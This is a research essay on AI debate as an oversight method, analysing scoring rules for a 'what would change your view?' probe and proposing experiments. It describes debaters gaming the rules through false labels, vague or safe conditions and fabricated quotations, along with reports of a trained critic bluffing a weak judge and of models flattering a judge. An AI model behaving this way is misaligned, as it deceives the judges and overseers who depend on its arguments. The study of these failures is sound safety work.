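Two debaters can agree on every figure about who pays the congestion charge and still disagree about whether it is unfair to poor drivers. A debater that answers "What would change your view?" with "nothing would" may therefore be telling the truth.

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), the economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" to a person if no conceivable change in their factual assumptions would lead them to revise it. A debater who holds a basic value judgment can't name a finding that would change it.

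A penalty on every uncheckable answer would therefore apply to honest value claims. Suppose the unfairness claim would move the judge 4 points towards scrapping the charge. With the 12.8-point penalty worked out earlier, the debater would be 8.8 points worse off than if it had not made the claim. It could learn to leave fairness out of its arguments, or to replace "unfair" with something that sounds measurable, such as "damaging to the city's social balance".

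People do something similar even without a scoring rule that rewards it. Liu and Ditto (2013) found in *What Dilemma?* that the more people considered an act immoral in itself, the less good they expected it to do. In *What Is Right Is Right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use the word "factualization" for building factual-looking justifications for moral judgments. Training debaters with a penalty on value claims would reward them for building such justifications.

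### Declaring a claim factual or evaluative

Developers could exempt value claims from the penalty by having the debater first declare whether its claim is factual or evaluative. If it declares the claim factual, it must name a checkable condition that would change its view or take the penalty. If it declares the claim evaluative, there is no penalty, but the judge weighs the claim by the judge's own values and doesn't treat it as a finding about the world.

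The rule works only if a false label costs more than it gains. Suppose a claim moves the judge 10 points as a fact and 4 points as a value. Calling a value claim factual then gains 6 points, so it pays unless the charge and the expected loss from refutation together exceed 6. In general, if the claim is worth F points as a fact and V as a value, the false label pays when

charge + expected loss from refutation < F − V.

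A debater will usually face only one of the two penalties, because it loses points for an uncheckable answer and risks refutation with a checkable one. Each penalty therefore has to exceed 6 points by itself. The next table uses the 12.8-point deduction and assumes that someone checks every condition. A refutation cancels the 10 points and moves the judge another 20 points the other way, for a total loss of 30.

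| Claim and answer to the probe | Points if declared factual | Points if declared evaluative |
|---|---|---|
| True traffic claim, real test (refuted 10% of the time) | 10 − 3 = 7 | 4 |
| False traffic claim, real test (refuted 60% of the time) | 10 − 18 = −8 | 4 |
| Unfairness claim, uncheckable answer | 10 − 12.8 = −2.8 | 4 |
| Unfairness claim, safe condition | 10 | 4 |

The penalty deters a debater from calling the unfairness claim a fact and then answering vaguely. It doesn't deter a debater that names a condition everyone knows is false, such as "if poor drivers had paid nothing". The earlier admissibility test should rule out this answer, because a judge who thinks the driving charge is fair doesn't expect poor drivers to have paid nothing either.

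An earlier proposal needs changing because debaters could exploit it with value claims. To protect honest debaters from gaps in the records, it waived the penalty unless the opponent could name an admissible condition that the debater had overlooked. No such condition exists for a pure value claim, so a debater could declare the unfairness claim factual, answer vaguely and keep all 10 points. The waiver should go only to debaters that can describe a measurement that would have settled the matter if someone had taken it. A debater can describe one for traffic on a street without counters, but not for unfairness itself.

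### Declaring a shaky fact a value

The table also shows an incentive in the opposite direction. A debater with a false claim about traffic expects to lose 8 points by defending it as a fact, but may gain 4 by saying instead that the charge is "right for a city that cares about its streets".

Psychologists have found that some people retreat to value claims when the facts go against them. In Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, Campbell and Friesen describe giving supposed scientific facts about same-sex marriage to 174 Americans who supported or opposed it. Participants on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the facts went against them, and more likely to say their view was based on facts when the facts supported them. The related journal article, *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (2015), proposes that untestable elements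 help people defend cherished beliefs.

This kind of retreat does little harm if the debater actually gives up the factual claim. The debater has swapped a claim worth 10 points for one worth 4, and the judge no longer has to deal with a false traffic figure. The retreat does harm when the debater escapes the check but keeps using the factual claim. Flew made a similar complaint about Hare's account of religion. If "You ought because it is God's will" asserts no more than "You ought", he wrote, the speaker has offered a fraudulent substitute for a reason, "a dialectical dud cheque". So a debater that has declared a claim evaluative shouldn't be able to cite it later as a reason to think that traffic fell. If the debater tries, the opponent can quote the declaration.

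The opponent can also reopen the abandoned question by claiming that the charge cut traffic by less than 10 percent, declaring this claim factual and naming its own condition. If the original claim was false, the opponent's claim is true and should be worth about 7 points, which gives the opponent a good reason to make it.

It also matters when debaters choose their labels. The participants in the marriage experiment chose theirs after reading the facts. Debaters could instead seal their labels together with their answers, before anyone looks up a reading. Then only a debater that already knew the reading could choose a label to suit it. Campbell and Friesen report another experiment that gives some support to raising the question of testability early. They reminded about half of 179 Americans that much of President Obama's performance could be tested against evidence, and then asked everyone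 to rate it. The reminder reduced polarisation between his supporters and opponents by about 40 percent. This suggests that people hold a view less extremely when they expect facts to bear on it, though less polarised ratings are not necessarily more accurate.

Honest debaters can also be pushed into making value claims. With the numbers in the table, the factual label is better only if the chance of refutation is below 20 percent, because at 20 percent it yields 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, the same as the value label. If checks refuted true claims more often than that, debaters with true claims about traffic would also start arguing about what is right for the city.

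### Claims that contain both

Most arguments about policy mix facts and values. "The charge is unfair because poor drivers pay most" contains a factual claim, that poor drivers pay most, and a principle, that a charge is unfair if poor drivers pay most. The debater should have to state the two separately, say what finding would change their view of the factual claim, and leave the principle to the judge.

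Separating the factual and value parts of a claim often shows that the factual part was unclear. Suppose a driver who earns 80,000 a year spends 1,000 on the charge, and one who earns 16,000 spends 400. The poorer driver pays less money but a larger share of income, 2.5 percent against 1.25. A debater that means the share could say it would withdraw the claim "if drivers in the poorest fifth of households spent a smaller share of their income on the charge than other drivers did".

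The judge should then weight the principle by the probability that the fact is true. Suppose the judge would move 8 points if poor drivers pay the larger share, and not at all otherwise. A judge who thinks this 70 percent likely should move 5.6 points before the check, and the total move should become 8 or 0 points after it. If the judge weighed the principle and the fact separately, a debater could lose the argument about who pays and still benefit from the judge's sympathy for poor drivers.

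Value judgments often rest on facts that nobody has mentioned. In an example Putnam quotes from Sen, someone says that a government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output. The judgment depends on a theory about what causes inflation. If the theory is wrong, the speaker may fall back on "The government should not do anything that leads to inflation", which may depend on further facts. A debater that loses the argument about who pays might similarly fall back on the view that any charge for using public streets is unfair. The debater should be free to do so, but this is a new claim, and a judge who cares about poor drivers may give it no weight.

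Some words are harder to divide into a description and a recommendation. Suppose the debater calls the charge "cruel" to people who work at night. Hare thought philosophers could divide such words this way, and Putnam argues that they can't. If "courageous" simply described whatever fits the normally accepted standards of courage, then anyone who said that those standards confuse courage with rashness would be contradicting themselves, and they plainly aren't. Putnam concludes that people can apply such words well only if they have learned to see things from an evaluative point of view.

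He may well be right, but a debate doesn't need a complete analysis of "cruel". The debater only has to state the facts it relies on, for example that night workers have no bus home, and say what would change its view of those facts. Whatever else "cruel" means is a question of value for the judge.

### Who decides what kind of claim it is

Debaters will call their own claim a value claim or a factual one, whichever helps them win, and their opponents will dispute that label for the same reason. A weak judge may not know which of them is right.

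Sen's definition suggests a way to test an evaluative label. The opponent describes a hypothetical finding and asks whether the debater would still make its claim. In the congestion dispute, it might ask, "Would the charge still be unfair if the city refunded every poor driver in full?" If the debater answers no, it admits that its claim depends on who pays, so it has to state that part as a fact and name a condition. It keeps the label if it answers yes, but the judge then knows that its complaint isn't about poor drivers' money.

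The test can't prove that a claim is purely evaluative. Putnam reports Sen's conclusion that we can show some value judgments to be non-basic but can't show any to be basic, because nobody has considered every possible circumstance. So a judge can't fairly demand proof that nothing would change a debater's view. It seems better to accept the debater's label until the opponent finds a case in which the debater would change its view, and to limit the opponent to perhaps three attempts so that they don't take up the whole debate.

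Even sincere speakers can be wrong about what would change their minds. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) examines values that people say they would never trade away, such as the view that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old forest. Asking people to think of counterexamples had some effect on these values. A debater that says "nothing would" and later concedes an exception may have been honest both times, so the judge shouldn't treat the change as evidence of a lie.

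Arguments, as well as evidence, can change a value judgment. People argue about principles and sometimes persuade each other, although the economist Lionel Robbins wrote that when people disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine". Suppose a debater says that a charge is unfair whenever it takes a larger share of income from the poor. An opponent can point out that bus fares do the same, and the debater must then accept that bus fares are unfair or explain the difference. So for claims about values, the opponent could ask what argument or comparison would change the debater's view. The judge can assess the answer without any measurement, although developers would have no outcome to score a forecast against.

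### Debates with no answer key

When a verdict depends on the judge's values, nobody can mark it right or wrong. The best evidence on such debates comes from the 2025 experiment in which Carro and colleagues measured models' beliefs before the models debated. From the debates, they could measure only who persuaded the judge, and how consistently. They could report accuracy in their 2026 study because its questions had known answers.

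Of the 300 questions they began with, 250 came from collections of moral and causal scenarios. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The other 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The four debaters were GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged them. Every pair of models debated each of the 145 questions that passed the consistency test. Each model argued both sides, taking three turns of about 200 words per debate. When the debaters wrote their turns simultaneously, the judge also read each debate in both orders, which gave 24 verdicts per question.

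All four models had an advantage when they defended the side they believed. This is encouraging for value claims in particular, because no check could have helped the honest side in those debates. But the result rests on the verdicts of one AI judge, and Carro and colleagues describe their method of measuring beliefs as relatively weak.

The judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5 percent of its verdicts on average, or about 20 out of 24, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Some of the agreement may also have come from easy questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. The agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were good, because a judge with strong values of its own would be just as consistent.

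Carro and colleagues also gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for the side it believed and one against. Without knowing which was which, GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Yet the debaters did better in whole debates when they argued for what they believed. If a judge demanded factual support for every value claim, the honest side might lose some of that advantage. This is speculative, because the two results come from different judges and the debaters had no debate training.

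When the models took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker, strongly in all but one pairing. A judge with nothing to check may give too much weight to whoever speaks last, which is another reason to have both debaters declare and defend their value claims simultaneously.

The most worrying result for the declaration rule is that models tended to abandon their own side for that of the judge described to them. Without a description, they rarely changed sides. The real judge had instructions to be objective and never adopted the described personality, so the models were giving up their positions to please a judge who didn't exist. Under the declaration rule, an evaluative claim earns points by matching the judge's values. Hiding those values would help at first, but debaters would still learn them from the rewards over many rounds of training.

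Developers could reduce this pressure by basing the training reward only on the factual parts of a debate, which the declarations already identify. Debaters would still present the evaluative parts for whoever makes the decision, and several judges with different values could weigh them. If those judges all accept the figures on who pays the congestion charge but disagree about whether it is unfair, the city's officials know that more traffic data won't settle the matter.

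## Testing whether the question helps honest debaters

The worry about the probe assumes that liars avoid saying things other people can check. Psychologists have tested this assumption on people in research on the Verifiability Approach. A liar has to give details to sound truthful, but any detail might expose the lie, so the liar should prefer details that can't be checked. For example, an investigator can check a card payment in a cafeteria, but not whether someone dropped a cigarette when a rabbit startled them.

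### What liars do in interviews

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher ran an early test in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (2014). They asked 38 people to write a true or false account of what they had done in a recent half-hour, and could classify 79 percent of the writers correctly by counting only the verifiable details.

Pooled results are more modest. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 studies with 1,532 participants and found that truth tellers gave more verifiable details than liars, by an average of 0.42 standard deviations (g = 0.42). *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) reports d = 0.49, on nearly the same scale, from 28 comparisons. The two analyses came out in the same year and probably share many studies, so they don't count as independent confirmation.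 Liars mostly differed by leaving out verifiable details, and neither analysis found good evidence that they give more unverifiable ones.

In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) repeated one of the most promising earlier experiments, after publicly registering their methods and predictions. They told 34 participants to steal and copy a statistics exam on the University of Amsterdam's campus, and 38 others to go about their normal business there. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to be innocent. The researchers warned them all that an interviewer would check their details, and offered those who seemed credible a place in a draw for €35. Truth tellers gave an average of 7.2 verifiable details and liars gave 3.8.

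That is an effect of d = 0.50, less than half the 1.14 in the original experiment. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen truth teller gives more verifiable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.98, so the true effect could be close to zero. The result is still valuable because each of the 13 earlier reports in a review that Verschuere and colleagues cite had at least one of the method's inventors as an author.

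Counting all details, verifiable or not, separated the two groups better, with an effect of 0.80. The same was true in the original experiment. So truthful people may differ from liars mainly in having more to say. That would be a problem for the probe, because debaters can easily exploit a judge that rewards length.

A judge who relied heavily on the verifiability of answers would also make verifiability a less useful signal. Suppose the effect is 0.5 and the counts follow bell curves. The best cut-off then classifies about 60 percent of truth tellers and 60 percent of liars correctly. If one debater's answer falls above the cut-off and the other's below, a judge who started out 60 percent sure of the more verifiable side should become about 77 percent sure, which is a vagueness discount of 17 points. In the small game, dishonest debaters switched to concrete answers at a discount of about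 13 points, so training against this judge would teach them to stop giving the vague answers that the judge relied on to identify them.

### Why trained debaters may behave differently

The students each wrote one statement, and only 46 percent of them thought the interviewer was likely to check it. A debater in training answers the probe thousands of times and learns from its rewards how often its answers are checked. The liars also had to make up an account of a quarter of an hour, while the truth tellers could rely on memory. Two debaters arguing about a congestion charge, however, may know the traffic data equally well.

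AI debaters also have a stronger incentive to appear credible than a student with a chance of winning €35, because their training rewards little else. The meta-analysis of 28 comparisons found a smaller effect when participants had such an incentive.

Whether anyone checks a debater's claims also affects what it learns. In one part of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to bluff by making up quotations from the solution it was attacking and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The bluffs often worked, even though the judge could have checked them against the solution and the problem, which it had been given.

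This behaviour is nearly the opposite of what the Verifiability Approach predicts. The critic made specific, checkable false statements because the judge wasn't checking them. So a dishonest debater may answer the probe concretely if it expects nobody to look up the reading, and vaguely if it expects someone to. An experiment on the probe has to measure how often anyone checks the answers as well as what debaters say.

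### Honest advantage in earlier experiments

The small game is based on the assumption that the honest side wins 60 percent of debates without the probe. Experiments with known answers give some idea of how realistic this is. When one debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy is the win rate of the debater with the right answer, whether or not that debater believes that answer.

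Much of the early work used reading comprehension. The debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and a judge who couldn't see it had to answer a question about it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a researcher who worked on several of these experiments, describes them. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters, who could show the judge quotations that the system had verified. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

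Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 with language models as debaters and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Fleming repeated the tests on a small scale in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, using 40 questions and GPT-4 Turbo in every role. The judge got 16 answers right without help and 33 after a debate, almost as many as the 34 it got right when it could read the story.

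Certified quotations and traffic readings are both useful to a judge because the judge can trust them without trusting the debater. These experiments therefore suggest that the probe will work best when debaters can point to records that the judge hasn't seen. In another 2024 study, a Google DeepMind group led by Zachary Kenton had weaker models judge debates on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone.

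*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for the conditions under which debate still helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge's score combined how well it recognised correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised that score by 14 to 16 points compared with consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

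In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program gives the wrong output, which the judge could then work through. In the other two pairings, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken and just summarised the disagreement. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. But if the pattern holds, a concrete answer to "What would change your view?" will help little when the judge treats it as one more opinion.

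Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream views about COVID-19 gained 15.2 percent in accuracy from debate, while sceptics gained 4.7 percent. Debate also helped the human judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, but consultancy did not make them more accurate. They were right 51.3 percent of the time before it and 48.8 percent after. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. A designer might therefore let judges overrule a refutation only when they are confident.

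These experiments mostly measured judges' accuracy with debaters that had no debate training. One exception is *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which trained debaters on the reading-comprehension task. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the closest evidence of how training might affect candid answers. One version of the critic's instructions was to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only when the judge voted against the solver. It learned to object to skipped steps and ambiguous wording in the problem, and it learned the same habits when told to argue as strongly as possible.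 If candid answers lost debates, training would probably also teach debaters to ignore an instruction to answer the probe honestly.

### Letting the judge ask questions

Some experiments have varied whether anyone could question the debaters. In Fleming's replication, the judge got 30 of 40 answers right when it could ask questions after each round and 33 when it couldn't. A difference of three debates could easily be chance, and Fleming notes that Khan and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary runs and dropped the questions from their main experiment.

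Letting the judge ask any question therefore seems to make little difference when the debaters are untrained. This tells us little about the effect of asking "What would change your view?", because the opposing debater asks that question about an argument it has already chosen to attack, whereas a weak judge may not pick a question that would expose a bad argument. Without training, the debaters also couldn't learn which kinds of answers win.

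### An experiment on the probe itself

A direct test would compare debates under four sets of rules:

- In the control group, nobody asks the probe.
- With the bare probe, each debater asks what evidence would change the other's view of its main claim, and the other answers however it likes.
- With commitment, both debaters seal an answer that fixes the measure, source, threshold and consequence before anyone looks up a reading.
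- With commitment and scoring, each debater also forecasts whether its condition will hold. Developers score the forecast against the judge's and take reward away for uncheckable answers.

Each of the four sets of rules needs debaters trained under it. Running one untrained model through all four would take much less compute, but it would show only how models answer before they learn which answers are rewarded. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also looked cooperative at that stage.

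The debate questions should have known answers, and both debaters should have records that they can quote but the judge can't see. Software can confirm that quotations are genuine, which prevents the kind of invented quotation that fooled the weakened judge. For some questions the relevant record should be missing, so that honest debaters sometimes have no checkable condition to name. The debaters should see the records before they answer the probe in half of the debates, and only afterwards in the other half. Comparing the two halves would show how much dishonest debaters gain by picking convenient data.

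To find out which debaters are honest, researchers could ask each model the questions several times before the debates, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2025 experiment on debaters' beliefs. They would repeat this during training, because training may change what a model believes. Each model would argue both sides of every question. Researchers would need a separate analysis for debates in which the honest debater was mistaken, because that debater should lose.

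The judge should be right about 60 percent of the time without the probe, because a judge as accurate as GPT-5.2 was in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues would leave too little room for improvement. Before training starts, the researchers should confirm that the judge checks the readings debaters mention. One version of the experiment could keep the judge fixed, and another could retrain it on the results of earlier debates, because how much a judge discounts vagueness depends on what it has learned about vague debaters.

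### What to measure

The main result is how often the honest side wins, but this figure alone could hide the harm the probe does. In the small game, the honest debater's 3-point loss disappears once it learns to be as vague as its opponent. An experiment that measured only fully trained debaters would find no difference from the control group, even though the probe had taught honest debaters to stop saying what would change their view.

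Researchers should therefore save copies of the debaters throughout training and test them against each other. Kenton and colleagues did this to see when each player was still improving. For the probe, the most useful match would pair an honest debater from early in training, which still gives concrete answers, with a dishonest one from later on. The control group needs the same pairing, because the later opponent will also have improved in other ways. If the honest debater does worse than its counterpart in the control group, the probe may put candid debaters at a disadvantage.

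The share of checkable answers on each side is just as important. The people or models who classify the answers shouldn't know which debater is honest. Coders can do this consistently. The two who classified details for Verschuere and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.93 out of 1 for verifiable details. However, they had a written scheme and two hours of training, and they classified alibis, which are probably easier to judge than conditions about traffic.

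False refutations are harder to measure because someone has to know both the reading and whether the claim is true. Suppose checks refute 10 percent of true claims, as in the small game. Measuring this rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 380 checks of true claims. If opponents check only half of the conditions, the test needs about 770 debates in which the honest side's claim is true and its condition can be checked.

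### How many debates it takes

The number of debates depends mostly on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

debates, where p₁ and p₂ are the honest win rates under the two sets of rules. The next table applies this to the win rates worked out earlier for the small game and for debaters that make excuses.

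| Honest win rates to tell apart | What the difference would show | Debates in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 69.3% | The benefit when both sides answer concretely | 410 |
| 63% and 69.3% | The benefit of commitment when dishonest debaters could otherwise explain away half of their refutations | 880 |
| 60% and 57% | The harm to a candid debater facing a vague one | 4,200 |

Detecting the harm takes about ten times as many debates as detecting the benefit, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. An experiment with 410 debates in each group would miss a real 3-point loss about 86 percent of the time. Researchers might then report that the probe helps when both sides answer concretely and does no detectable harm otherwise, even though their experiment was too small to detect that harm reliably.

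An experiment of the usual size could miss even the benefit. Carro and colleagues' reported percentages imply that their main debate condition had about 92 human judges. That was enough to detect a rise of 16 points, but two groups of 92 would detect the difference between 60 and 69.3 percent only about a quarter of the time. Testing all three versions of the probe against the control group also raises the risk of a false positive. A standard correction for this increases the required sample to about 550 debates per group to detect the benefit and 5,600 to detect the harm.

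These figures assume that every debate is independent. Kenton and colleagues warn that attempts at the same question are correlated, because the question's difficulty largely determines the outcome, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. If each question appears in ten debates and the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of debates grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 4,200 to about 11,800.

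Using the same questions in every group turns this problem into an advantage, because researchers can compare the results question by question. If each question appears once per group and the result differs between groups for only 20 percent of questions, detecting a 3-point loss takes about 1,740 questions, which is still a large set but a more realistic one.

More debates can't make up for too few training runs. Two debaters trained under identical rules will differ somewhat by chance, and every debate with the same trained model shares that model's quirks. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 3-point difference takes roughly eight runs in each group, however many debates each run contributes. The full experiment on the probe might therefore need more than 30 training runs, which is a lot for a single question. By comparison, Kenton and colleagues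 had three runs of their baseline and four of debate.

### A cheaper first step

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) describes a way to imitate some effects of training without changing the model. The researchers sample many answers from a debater, have the judge score them, and select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. On 28 coding, mathematics and logic questions, selecting solutions this way sometimes made them more convincing to the judge but less accurate. Adding a critic generally helped, but selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference overall.

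The same method could show which answers to the probe a judge rewards. Researchers could sample 50 answers from each debater, complete each debate and record the judge's verdict. Suppose 20 percent of the answers are vague and the judge always scores those higher. The highest-scoring of ten random answers would then be vague 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Such a judge would almost certainly train debaters to be vague, and the researchers would know to change the judge or the rules before training begins.

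Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question to sample 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The pilot would require far fewer calls to the model because it would sample only answers to the probe. But selection can't show habits that carry over from one question to the next or strategies that the untrained model almost never tries, so a good result in the pilot wouldn't guarantee that training goes well.

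### Signs that the rules are failing

Several failures would barely change the honest win rate at first, or would change it for reasons that the win rate can't explain. Other measurements can reveal them earlier:

| Failure | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Both sides turn vague | The share of checkable answers falls for honest and dishonest debaters alike |
| Safe conditions multiply | Nearly all answers are checkable, but checks rarely refute false claims |
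| Debaters relabel factual claims as value claims | More claims carry the evaluative label on questions that have a factual answer |
| Opponents learn to produce false refutations | Checks refute true claims more often as training continues |

A rise in vagueness should be quick to detect. About 90 debates at each of two points in training are enough to detect a fall in the share of checkable answers from 70 to 50 percent, far fewer than are needed to detect any change in the win rate. If honest debaters become vague before dishonest ones do, the judge is probably penalising candour. If only dishonest debaters become vague, the judge can use vagueness as a sign of dishonesty, though dishonest debaters are likely to adapt.

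Safe conditions are easier to miss, because a high share of checkable answers looks like success. If half of the dishonest side's conditions became safe ones, checks would refute about 30 percent of false claims, down from 60 percent in the small game. Researchers could detect that drop with around 40 checks of false claims before and after. They should also record how much the judge's belief changes after each check, since a debater may find conditions that sound risky but give the judge no useful information when checked.

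To catch debaters relabelling factual claims as value claims, the experiment needs some plainly factual questions, such as whether traffic fell by at least 10 percent. Debaters have little honest reason to rest their case on values when answering these. If they increasingly argue about what is "right for the city" anyway, that would suggest they are using the value exemption to avoid saying what would change their view, especially if dishonest debaters do it more often. On questions that mix facts and values, the same trend could be harmless, so researchers would have to read the debates to tell.

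Developers should respond fastest to a rise in false refutations. If the rate climbs during training from 10 percent towards 44 percent, the level at which two concrete answers stopped helping in the small game, developers should stop penalising vague answers until they find the cause. The opponent may have learned to search for one bad month, or the standard conditions may be measuring the wrong thing.
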